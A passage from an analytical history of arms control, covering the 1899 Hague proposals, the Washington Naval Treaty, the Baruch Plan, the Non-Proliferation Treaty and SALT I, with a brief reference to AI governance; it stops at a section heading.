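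The Spectator reported in January 1899 that Austrian newspapers considered Russia's proposals impractical, although Austria stood to gain more from a freeze than any other country. One Viennese paper suspected that Russia expected a war soon. The suspicion had some basis, because Russia had just taken Port Arthur in northern China, and money saved on guns for Europe could have supported its expansion in Asia. Russia went to war with Japan in 1904.

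Governments still sent delegates, partly because refusing would have looked bad to liberals and pacifists at home, as EBSCO notes. The conference produced rules for land warfare and a Permanent Court of Arbitration for disputes between states. It also banned shells that spread poison gas, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons. On Russia's proposed arms freeze, it resolved only that limiting military spending was "extremely desirable". Russia adopted a quick-firing field gun of its own in 1900.

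### Was the Tsar sincere?

Some Russian scholars give the Tsar more credit. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, accept that Russia's economy was lagging but stress the growth of the peace movement and the Tsar's own convictions. They cite the historian A. V. Ignatyev, who thought Russia had no systematic foreign policy at the time, so much depended on attitudes the Tsar had formed through upbringing, experience and advice. Their article is openly patriotic, but it reports that Leo Tolstoy called the proposal hypocritical.

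Russian diplomats worked with the peace campaigners in what the historian Leonid Istyagin, drawing on new archive material, calls an "unprecedented alliance". A government would have had reason to encourage such a movement whether it wanted to restrain its rivals or agreed with the campaigners.

Cost explains the timing of Russia's proposal better than idealism does. Russia asked for the freeze just as it faced a large bill, and only months after it had taken Port Arthur. Nicholas may well have believed in the proposal, though his ministers liked it because it would save money.

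Russia would probably have kept to the freeze it proposed in 1899, at least for the first few years. It proposed the freeze because it couldn't afford new weapons, so it would have had little to gain from cheating until its finances improved.

The journalist who reported the Kuropatkin story later published a fuller and more damaging version, in which Witte was looking for a way to trick Austria into putting off buying the guns so that Russia's war minister could get ahead of future enemies. This is evidence of bad faith, but the account includes no plan to agree to a freeze and then buy the guns secretly, and Kuropatkin's original proposal would have left both empires without them. The circular looks like an attempt at a lopsided limit, and the case that it was also an insincere commitment rests mostly on this one witness's account.

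### Hughes's offer

The United States was in the opposite position in 1921, because it could outbuild Japan. Even so, on November 12, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt to building *capital ships*, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers. He then listed the ships that each navy should scrap.

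Markle (1985) writes in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* that Hughes based the limits on existing strength because he expected a debate about each country's needs to go on forever. The result was a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, roughly the balance at the time. France and Italy later accepted 1.75 each.

| | Capital ships given up under Hughes's plan | Tonnage given up | Treaty limit, in tons |
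|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | about 846,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 23 | about 583,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 25 | about 449,000 | 315,000 |

The number of ships overstates Japan's sacrifice, because eight of the 25 ships it would give up had been planned but not begun. The tonnage figure excludes those eight. The United States would scrap 15 ships already under construction. The final treaty changed some details of the proposal, but the United States still gave up the most.

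The General Board, a panel of senior American naval officers, wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's, but Congress was unlikely to pay for a much larger navy. Hughes settled for less, partly because a ratio in a treaty was worth more than ships that might never be built.

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American advantage would be 1.43 to 1 at 70 percent and 1.67 to 1 at 60 percent. Under the final limits, the difference between 60 and 70 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

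### Reading Japan's instructions

Herbert Yardley ran a secret American codebreaking office in New York, later known as the Black Chamber. It had broken Japan's diplomatic codes, and its staff of fourteen produced several thousand translations during the Washington conference, according to the NSA history *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*.

The most important telegram left Tokyo on November 28, and Yardley's office decoded it on December 2. It told the Japanese delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain, and Markle describes the four positions it set out:

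1. Ask for 70 percent.
2. If necessary, accept 65 percent.
3. If that fails, accept 60 percent, provided that Japan keeps the new battleship Mutsu and the powers reduce or freeze their Pacific fortifications.
4. Avoid Hughes's original plan if possible.

Hughes therefore knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if it got something in return. Yardley later compared the negotiation to playing stud poker "after you see your opponent's hole card".

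Other telegrams showed that Japan's threats were weak. On December 1 the head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan below the 60 percent it was resisting. Tokyo also told the delegation that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support the demand for 70 percent, so Hughes had reason to doubt that Japanese public opinion made compromise impossible.

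The codebreaking may not have changed the result. Hughes had told the American ambassador in Tokyo on November 27, before the key telegram was sent, that he would stand by the original proposal. The ambassador was already reporting that Japan's government badly wanted an agreement. The historian John Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, adds that the New York Times had guessed how low Japan would go, and that American and British pressure might have produced the same ratio anyway. Reading the telegrams probably made it less risky for Hughes to refuse a compromise.

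### What Japan received

By December 12, Japan had accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific. Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, soon agreed that Japan could keep the Mutsu, and in exchange the United States and Britain could each keep or build newer ships.

The delegates spent another six weeks arguing over which islands the freeze covered. The United States agreed not to fortify the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians any further. Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores, the Kuriles, Okinawa and several smaller islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands.

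This made up for much of what Japan lost on the ratio. A fleet needs docks, fuel and repairs, and an American fleet sailing from Hawaii would have to cross more than 3,000 nautical miles to reach Japan. Without strong bases in Guam or the Philippines, it would arrive at less than full strength. Katō told Tokyo that a freeze there would be "very advantageous to the national defence of Japan".

Hughes gave up little in return for Katō's agreement, since he knew that Congress would not fund large Pacific bases. Even after the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the House of Representatives refused in 1939 to fund improvements to the harbor at Guam. Japan captured the poorly defended island in December 1941.

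It is hard to say who gained most. The ratio locked in an American lead over Japan, as one would expect from arms control for advantage. But Ferris concludes that Japan did better in naval terms than the United States or Britain, because it was the weakest of the three and would have fallen much further behind in a race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō thought limits could favor Japan because they would also reduce the American fleet that threatened it. On paper, the United States slowed itself more than it slowed Japan, but much of what it gave up was potential it might not have used.

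### The race moves to cruisers and carriers

The treaty limited the number of capital ships but not the number of cruisers, which are smaller, faster warships used to scout and to protect or attack trade. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Navies began building cruisers up to both limits.

Britain and Japan built more of these ships than the United States, which had the right to match them, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. Ferris estimates that the real naval strength of Britain, the United States and Japan shifted almost to 5:4:3, which means Japan rose from 60 to nearly 75 percent of American strength without breaking the treaty ratio.

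A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the ratio to cruisers. Britain wanted a higher total than any American government would pay to match, and Japan again asked for 70 percent. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got about 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

Competition also moved into aircraft carriers. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* connects the Washington agreements with this shift and with the course of the Pacific war. The treaty limited carrier tonnage, but navies had so few carriers in 1922 that they had plenty of room to build more. It also let countries convert some unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan built Akagi and Kaga this way, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The limits had shifted money from capital ships,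 which were becoming less important, to carriers, which were becoming decisive. Cold War limits on missile numbers later encouraged improvements in quality in much the same way.

### Violations and Japan's departure

The treaty had no inspectors. Foreign naval attachés could count battleships, which took years to build in yards that were hard to hide, and no signatory is known to have secretly built an extra one. Judging a ship's weight from a distance was much harder, and the documented cheating involved tonnage. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly 1,000 tons or more, as did Italy's Zara class. The United States also stretched the rules by listing the carriers Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, leaving out about 3,000 tons of protection that it argued the treaty allowed.

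Americans also suspected Japan of secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which banned military bases there. Later research mostly dates serious construction to the end of the 1930s, after Japan had left both the League and the naval treaties.

These violations don't show that Japan signed insincerely in 1922. Katō Tomosaburō had argued for the treaty within his own government, and an extra tenth on a cruiser's tonnage was a small gain compared with a secret battleship. Control of Japanese policy later shifted. Katō died in 1923, and officers known as the Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, came to see the ratio as a humiliation. The London treaty made them angrier, and in 1933 and 1934 they forced many of the treaty's supporters out of the navy.

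Japan then withdrew as the treaty allowed, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. At a new conference in London, it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. The treaty did not ban design work, and Japan's naval architects had been studying much larger battleships since 1934. In November 1937 Japan began building the first of these ships, the Yamato, which weighed about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty's limit of 35,000.

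In 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the American fleet, which used the industrial capacity that Hughes had traded away. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their navy, then at about 70 percent of American strength, would fall to 30 percent by 1944.

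## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had about nine and kept the number secret. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, dates the start of Stalin's crash program to catch up to the previous August. Within five days of each other that June, the two governments proposed getting rid of the bomb, but each wanted the steps taken in an order that would have bound the other side first.

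### Inspection first or disarmament first

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and would inspect and license the rest. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), and the official report behind it give roughly this order:

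1. Governments agree on a charter for the authority and on penalties for violations.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. It takes over the plants that can make material for bombs and spreads such plants around the world.
4. Once the system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over what it knows.

Baruch also proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China should lose their Security Council vetoes over punishment for atomic violations. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would leave the Council little time to debate the violation.

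The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on June 19 with two resolutions, described in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the American Congress. Under the first, governments would ban the production and use of atomic bombs, destroy all existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish their own violators. The second would set up two committees, one on sharing scientific information and one on ways to ensure compliance. Gromyko refused any change to the veto.

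Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and might be making more. Most of the plan was based on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report assured the American government that if the arrangement collapsed halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position", since the plants would still be on American soil.

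The American advantage might have outlasted the transition too. The political scientist Joseph Nogee (1960) points out in *The diplomacy of disarmament* that the plan would have barred the Soviet Union from the research it needed to make a bomb, while Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to make one.

Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs within three months in return for a Soviet promise not to build any. With no inspectors in place, discovering a secret Soviet project would have depended largely on spies. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had already warned that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so without the bomb the United States would be the weaker power.

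But Gromyko's proposal would not have disarmed the United States as completely as it seemed to. The Soviet side wanted to destroy the bombs but agreed that the nuclear fuel inside them should be kept, which Americans could have used to make new bombs. The Soviet Union would also have had no inspectors in the United States.

At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that a ban on the atomic bomb should not have to wait for a full control system, which would take a long time to work out. He called the American plan an attempt to secure a monopoly. He added that governments had already outlawed poison gas in war and could do the same with the atomic bomb. The comparison was poor because the 1925 gas treaty banned only use, so governments could keep stocks to deter each other, and several did.

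### The "joker"

Nogee thinks both governments wrote their proposals partly to have them refused. In his account, each plan combined popular ideas with at least one feature that the other side could not accept. He calls this feature the *joker*. When the other side rejected the plan, the proposer could tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament. Nogee developed the argument with another political scientist, John Spanier, in their 1962 book *The Politics of Disarmament*.

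In 1946, the Soviet and American proposals each contained a "joker", a condition the other side was sure to reject. The Soviet joker was a ban on atomic weapons without a working system of control, and the American one was an end to the Security Council veto. Nogee argues that Baruch's plan didn't need to end the veto, since the United Nations Charter already let countries defend themselves together without the Council's permission. The United States never offered to drop the demand, even though Soviet opposition to weakening the veto was well known.

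The theory explains why the two sides in later negotiations seemed to get closer without ever reaching agreement. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the major powers cut their troops by a third, which would have preserved its lead in numbers. In 1955 it accepted almost exactly the ceilings that Western governments had suggested in 1952, 1 to 1.5 million troops for the largest powers, but only if all countries closed their military bases abroad, which would have broken up the Western alliance. When Soviet negotiators kept pressing for the low ceilings in 1956, the United States rejected its own side's earlier numbers and proposed 2.5 million.

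Something similar happened in negotiations over nuclear tests. In June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to international inspection of a test ban, with control posts on its own territory. The United States accepted this in principle, but now insisted that both sides also stop producing nuclear fuel for weapons. Nogee considers this condition a joker because it would have required inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse.

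One weakness of the theory is that a joker looks the same as a sincere demand that the other side strongly opposes. Nogee admits that some of his examples may have been bargaining points, or compromises between officials who disagreed. The United States dropped its condition on nuclear fuel in early 1959. Four years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without sending inspectors. At least some of the proposals were therefore steps toward a treaty.

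### What the American authors wanted

The people who drafted the American plan wanted different things from it. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led a board of five consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The board worked on little else for more than seven weeks. Its first draft hardly discussed how to protect the American lead during the transition, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, made the board add a section about it.

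General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted this section to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants agreed that the change had to be gradual, but they worried that putting such distrust in writing would make other countries less likely to accept the plan. According to Wu, they made the revision unhappily.

This is good evidence that the consultants were sincere. They also said plainly that the plan would end the American monopoly, and that the information it required the United States to share might help a rival build a bomb about a year sooner. They had a selfish reason to accept this. They expected the monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway, so the United States would be trading a temporary advantage for lasting protection against surprise attack.

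Baruch seems to have been sincere about the veto clause as well, although Nogee treats it as a joker. He first wanted to negotiate the abolition of all major weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes refused to widen the talks. Baruch then insisted on penalties because he thought that a plan without them would only warn people that a bomb was coming. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed him and warned that penalties would not work in the politics of the time.

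The plan was still lopsided. The United States would have lost little by giving up the veto in 1946, because it could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. The Soviet Union was nearly always in the minority, so the veto was its main protection. When the Atomic Energy Commission voted on its report that December, ten of its twelve members voted in favor, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

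Other Americans cared more about winning the argument. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946). He doubted that a logical reply would be enough, and suggested "boldly recapturing moral ascendancy" by offering to discuss the control of every weapon. In July, Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

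Truman's letter is compatible with an honest plan to disarm last. But Wu found that American negotiators never defined the conditions under which they would give up the bomb, beyond saying that safeguards had to be effective. They also paid little attention to what the Soviet Union would need in order to agree. In July 1946, weeks after the talks began, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Soviet officials could reasonably doubt that the United States would ever give up its weapons.

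NIPP (2025), a skeptical history of disarmament, counts 1946 as one of only two times American leaders seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons. Nogee doesn't dispute their sincerity either, but he wonders whether Congress would have approved the American plan if the Soviet Union had accepted it. The plan looks most like arms control for advantage, written by people who disagreed about how much advantage to keep and for how long.

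The evidence against the Soviet proposal is stronger. In July 1946 Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position on this point, and proposed adding a call for permanent international inspection. Stalin agreed within two days, but none of this slowed the Soviet bomb project.

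Holloway also quotes Gromyko's recollection, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give his up either. This comes close to describing an insincere commitment, but it is a late recollection of what Stalin would have done. Nobody ever signed the treaty, so the Soviet bomb project did not violate it. The Soviet Union had another reason to resist inspectors, who might have discovered how weak the war had left it. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much.

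In 1948 the General Assembly voted 40 to 6 to approve the plan that had grown out of Baruch's. Wu thinks the vote was more useful as propaganda than as a step toward agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, and the talks ended that November. Neither proposal had slowed the other country, and the years of talks had not delayed the Soviet project.

### A treaty with two kinds of member

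By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree to limit other countries' nuclear weapons than their own. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and diplomats expected many more countries to follow. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other countries join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

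Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Nuclear states make no such promise, though under Article I they may not give the weapons away or help non-nuclear states build them. Only non-nuclear states must accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material.

The non-nuclear states got Articles IV and VI in return. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can. In Article VI, all members agree to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty for general disarmament.

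The treaty is thus about as lopsided as a limit can be, and nearly every country has joined it. An example with made-up numbers helps explain why. Suppose having a bomb is worth 2 to a country, and each neighbor that has one subtracts 1. If a country and its three neighbors all get the bomb, each gets 2 − 3 = −1. If none of them does, each gets 0. The American and Soviet bombs don't affect the comparison, because they exist in both cases.

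Each of the four countries would still like to be the only one with a bomb, which is why inspection matters. Inspections under the treaty are inconvenient for a country, but it also benefits when its neighbors are inspected.

Many governments had other reasons to join. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb. They worried more that inspectors might slow their nuclear industries or learn their trade secrets while American companies escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The offer removed one of the inequalities that bothered rich allies most, though it did little to limit American weapons.

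Poorer countries wanted reactors and training, and Article IV gave them a claim to both. Some governments joined under pressure. South Korea had begun a secret weapons program in the early 1970s. It ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States, which defended it against North Korea, was pushing it to end the program. Many members probably couldn't have built a bomb anyway. For those members the treaty was shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word, so their perfect compliance shows little about its strength.

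### A cartel of two

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed enforcement as well as the bargain these explanations describe, in which each country weighed the terms for itself. Some countries wanted the bomb more than anything the treaty offered, so somebody had to force them to comply. The two superpowers could do this only by working together, like companies in a cartel that punish anyone who breaks the agreed price. Enforcement was feasible only because most other countries complied voluntarily.

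Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that new nuclear powers had caused inside each superpower's alliance. France, for example, left NATO's military command in 1966, and China had broken with Moscow before its first test. A superpower could protect or threaten an ally less easily once the ally had its own bomb. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of collusion in how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, including data on how they reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules.

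The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies in the Cold War, also cooperated outside the treaty. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American intelligence confirmed the find, and Western governments pressed South Africa to call off the test, even though South Africa was friendlier to the West than to the Soviet Union.

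Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies found little effect. More than thirty countries have explored building a bomb, and nine now have one. Other factors, such as the cost of a bomb or the protection that allies provide, could also explain why so few do. Their effects are hard to separate from the treaty's because the superpowers used aid and protection to get countries to join.

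Enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had gaps. Iraq joined in 1969 and later ran a secret weapons program that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The superpowers' collusion on the treaty differed from most tactics that rivals use against each other, because it mainly limited third parties. Each superpower still gained something against the other. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany, and the United States dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet during the negotiations. This made the Soviet Union safer from an American ally without requiring it to give up any of its own weapons.

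### The promise in Article VI

Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers never meant to disarm. The drafting history gives them some support. The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article under which the nuclear states would negotiate specific measures, including an end to all nuclear tests and the elimination of their stockpiles. The superpowers accepted an article but left out the list of measures. They also extended the duty to negotiate from the nuclear states to every member of the treaty.

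The Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1968 and its peak in 1986. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995, its members made it permanent, partly in return for a promise to complete a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

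The nuclear powers reply that they promised to negotiate in good faith, not to disarm by a certain date. They point out that the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now, mostly because of American and Russian cuts. They also stress that Article VI covers general disarmament and applies to every party to the treaty, so countries without nuclear weapons share responsibility for the conditions that would make disarmament safe.

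The International Court of Justice rejected part of this defense in 1996. Its judges advised unanimously that members must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The opinion is not binding, and the judges set no deadline. The defense has also become harder to make since February 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

Still, slow disarmament doesn't prove that the promise was insincere in 1968. On the day the treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on limiting their missiles. A fairer criticism may be that the superpowers deliberately promised very little. A government can break a promise to negotiate without anyone being able to prove it, because it can always blame the other side when talks produce nothing.

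### What makes an unequal limit acceptable

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to accept American nuclear superiority for an unknown number of years, yet two decades later most of the world accepted permanent inequality under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main difference was which countries each state feared. The Baruch Plan would have let the Soviet Union's chief rival keep its bombs during that period, whereas most non-nuclear states were more worried about their neighbors, who had to accept the same restrictions. Some non-nuclear states also depended on a nuclear power for protection.

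Countries with a nuclear rival to match were much harder to persuade. India refused to join a treaty that gave China a privileged status and denied it to India. Pakistan would not join without India. China called the treaty discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, when its right to keep its bombs was already secure. A country trying to catch up with the leader gains little from a rule that restrains other followers, which is one difficulty with proposals that would leave China behind in AI.

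The timing of benefits also matters. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have access to nuclear technology and see their neighbors inspected while they comply, and they can leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its nuclear project and its secrecy early, then waited for the United States to do its part.

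Ukraine took a similar risk in 1994. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and agreed to send Russia the roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads left on its territory after the Soviet collapse. In return, it received reactor fuel and promises from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but Ukraine had no way to get them back after Russia broke its promise.

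## SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

President Johnson announced the missile talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969, after Richard Nixon had taken office. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements in May 1972, together called SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

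Both sides mostly kept these limits, and historians can now read what American officials hoped to gain from them. Nixon secretly recorded about 100 substantive conversations on SALT between February and May 1971 alone, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*.

### Missiles, warheads and interceptors

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), usually launched from an underground silo, carries a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. Submarines carry similar missiles, which are much harder for an enemy to find. In the 1960s, most missiles could hit only one target each.

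A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) releases several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. Its Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried about ten.

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads with radar and destroys them with interceptor missiles. An attacker can overwhelm it by sending more warheads. If a country has 100 interceptors and each stops one warhead, an enemy that wants 200 warheads to get through has to send 300. If the defender builds another 100 interceptors, the enemy needs 400 warheads. It can add the extra 100 with only 34 missiles if each carries three warheads, so both arsenals grow without making anyone safer.

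According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles when the talks began and had not added any since 1967. The Soviet Union was building both kinds quickly, including the SS-9, a heavy ICBM that could carry a much larger payload than the American Minuteman. The United States led in warheads and long-range bombers.

### What the Nixon administration wanted

Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, a missile defense system with 12 sites. As Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American computing and electronics would eventually make Safeguard far better than any Soviet system. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then turned to a strict treaty, to limit Soviet missile defenses to the level Congress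 would fund for the United States.

One option the United States offered in April 1970 would have let each side defend only its capital. Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) suggests that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. If so, the offer was a joker in Nogee's sense, and it failed. The Soviets were interested, and Laird worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard.

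Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer anyway. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile silos in the Midwest. So in 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed that the United States place thousands of interceptors beside the silos while the Soviets kept only their defenses around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger dropped the idea because they thought the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. According to Burr, Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles.

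On offensive weapons, the administration wanted to stop a Soviet buildup that it could not then match. An unnamed American official explained the bargain in secret notes from about May 1972, available as the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine would not be ready until at least 1978, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The agreements did not affect MIRVs, the main American program under way, so the United States was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own".

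The official was preparing answers for critics who thought the deal favored Moscow, and so had a reason to exaggerate the American gains. The official also conceded in the notes that the Soviets may not have planned to build more ICBMs. But Maurer reports that Laird made much the same case to Nixon in private. He argued that the United States could stay ahead under SALT I by cheaply making Minuteman more accurate.

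Other officials, such as Secretary of State William Rogers and chief negotiator Gerard Smith, wanted strict ABM limits for the sake of stability. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* notes that Nixon and Kissinger also wanted a deal as part of *détente*, their policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Nixon, who faced an election in 1972, was anxious to get the credit himself. Kissinger appealed to both stability and advantage when he told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

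### What Moscow wanted

The Soviet Union mainly wanted to stop American missile defense. In December 1970 it formally proposed reaching an ABM agreement first and leaving limits on offensive missiles for later. This would have restricted missile defense, where the Americans expected to lead, while allowing the Soviet missile buildup to continue.

Moscow had reason to fear an American missile defense more than it valued its own. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system. A better American system might have worked against a Soviet force already damaged by an American first strike. Kissinger saw this as an advantage, and told Nixon in 1969 that banning ABMs was probably not in the American interest because a ban would make it easier for the Soviets to retaliate.

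Kissinger insisted on linking limits on ABMs to limits on offensive missiles. In January 1971 he secretly offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an ABM agreement in return for a freeze on new ICBMs, without telling Rogers or Smith. Moscow eventually agreed, and the two governments announced the framework on May 20.

The American offer was valuable only if the Soviets believed that Congress might otherwise fund Safeguard. Nixon urged senators not to undercut it and wanted his staff to quash stories that the White House doubted the program. After the deal, he told Kissinger that "we couldn't get any more ABM sites", according to the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Like Hughes in 1922, Nixon had traded away weapons that Congress probably would not have funded.

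Soviet officials could read about the Senate votes in American newspapers, so Nixon probably didn't fool them completely. But Congress had come close to funding more sites in 1970 and might have changed its mind again, and a treaty protected Moscow against that risk.

### The limits of 1972

The missile ceilings below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the missile defense figures from the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, and the bomber counts from the May 1972 briefing notes.

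| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |
| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |
| Long-range bombers | No limit (about 450) | No limit (about 190) |

Neither country could reach its ceiling on submarine missile tubes without retiring older missiles. The Soviet Union started with 740 tubes and could add 210 by giving up an equal number of old launchers, and the United States could add 54 in the same way.

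The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 38 percent more missile launchers than the United States. It did not limit missile accuracy, American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, or Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at western Europe.

The ABM Treaty banned any defense of a whole country and any ABM system based at sea, in the air or in space. It allowed research, and testing of ground-based systems at agreed ranges. Stability advocates had wanted to ban ABMs entirely, because inspectors would then not have to distinguish legal tests from illegal ones. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. In 1974 the two countries reduced the number of ABM sites allowed to one each.

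The two sides had also discussed MIRVs, but each proposed a limit that suited itself. The United States, which had already tested MIRVs, offered to ban further testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon that American engineers already understood. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspections. It could then have caught up by testing while the United States stopped building. Neither side accepted the other's proposal.

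### The growth in Soviet warheads

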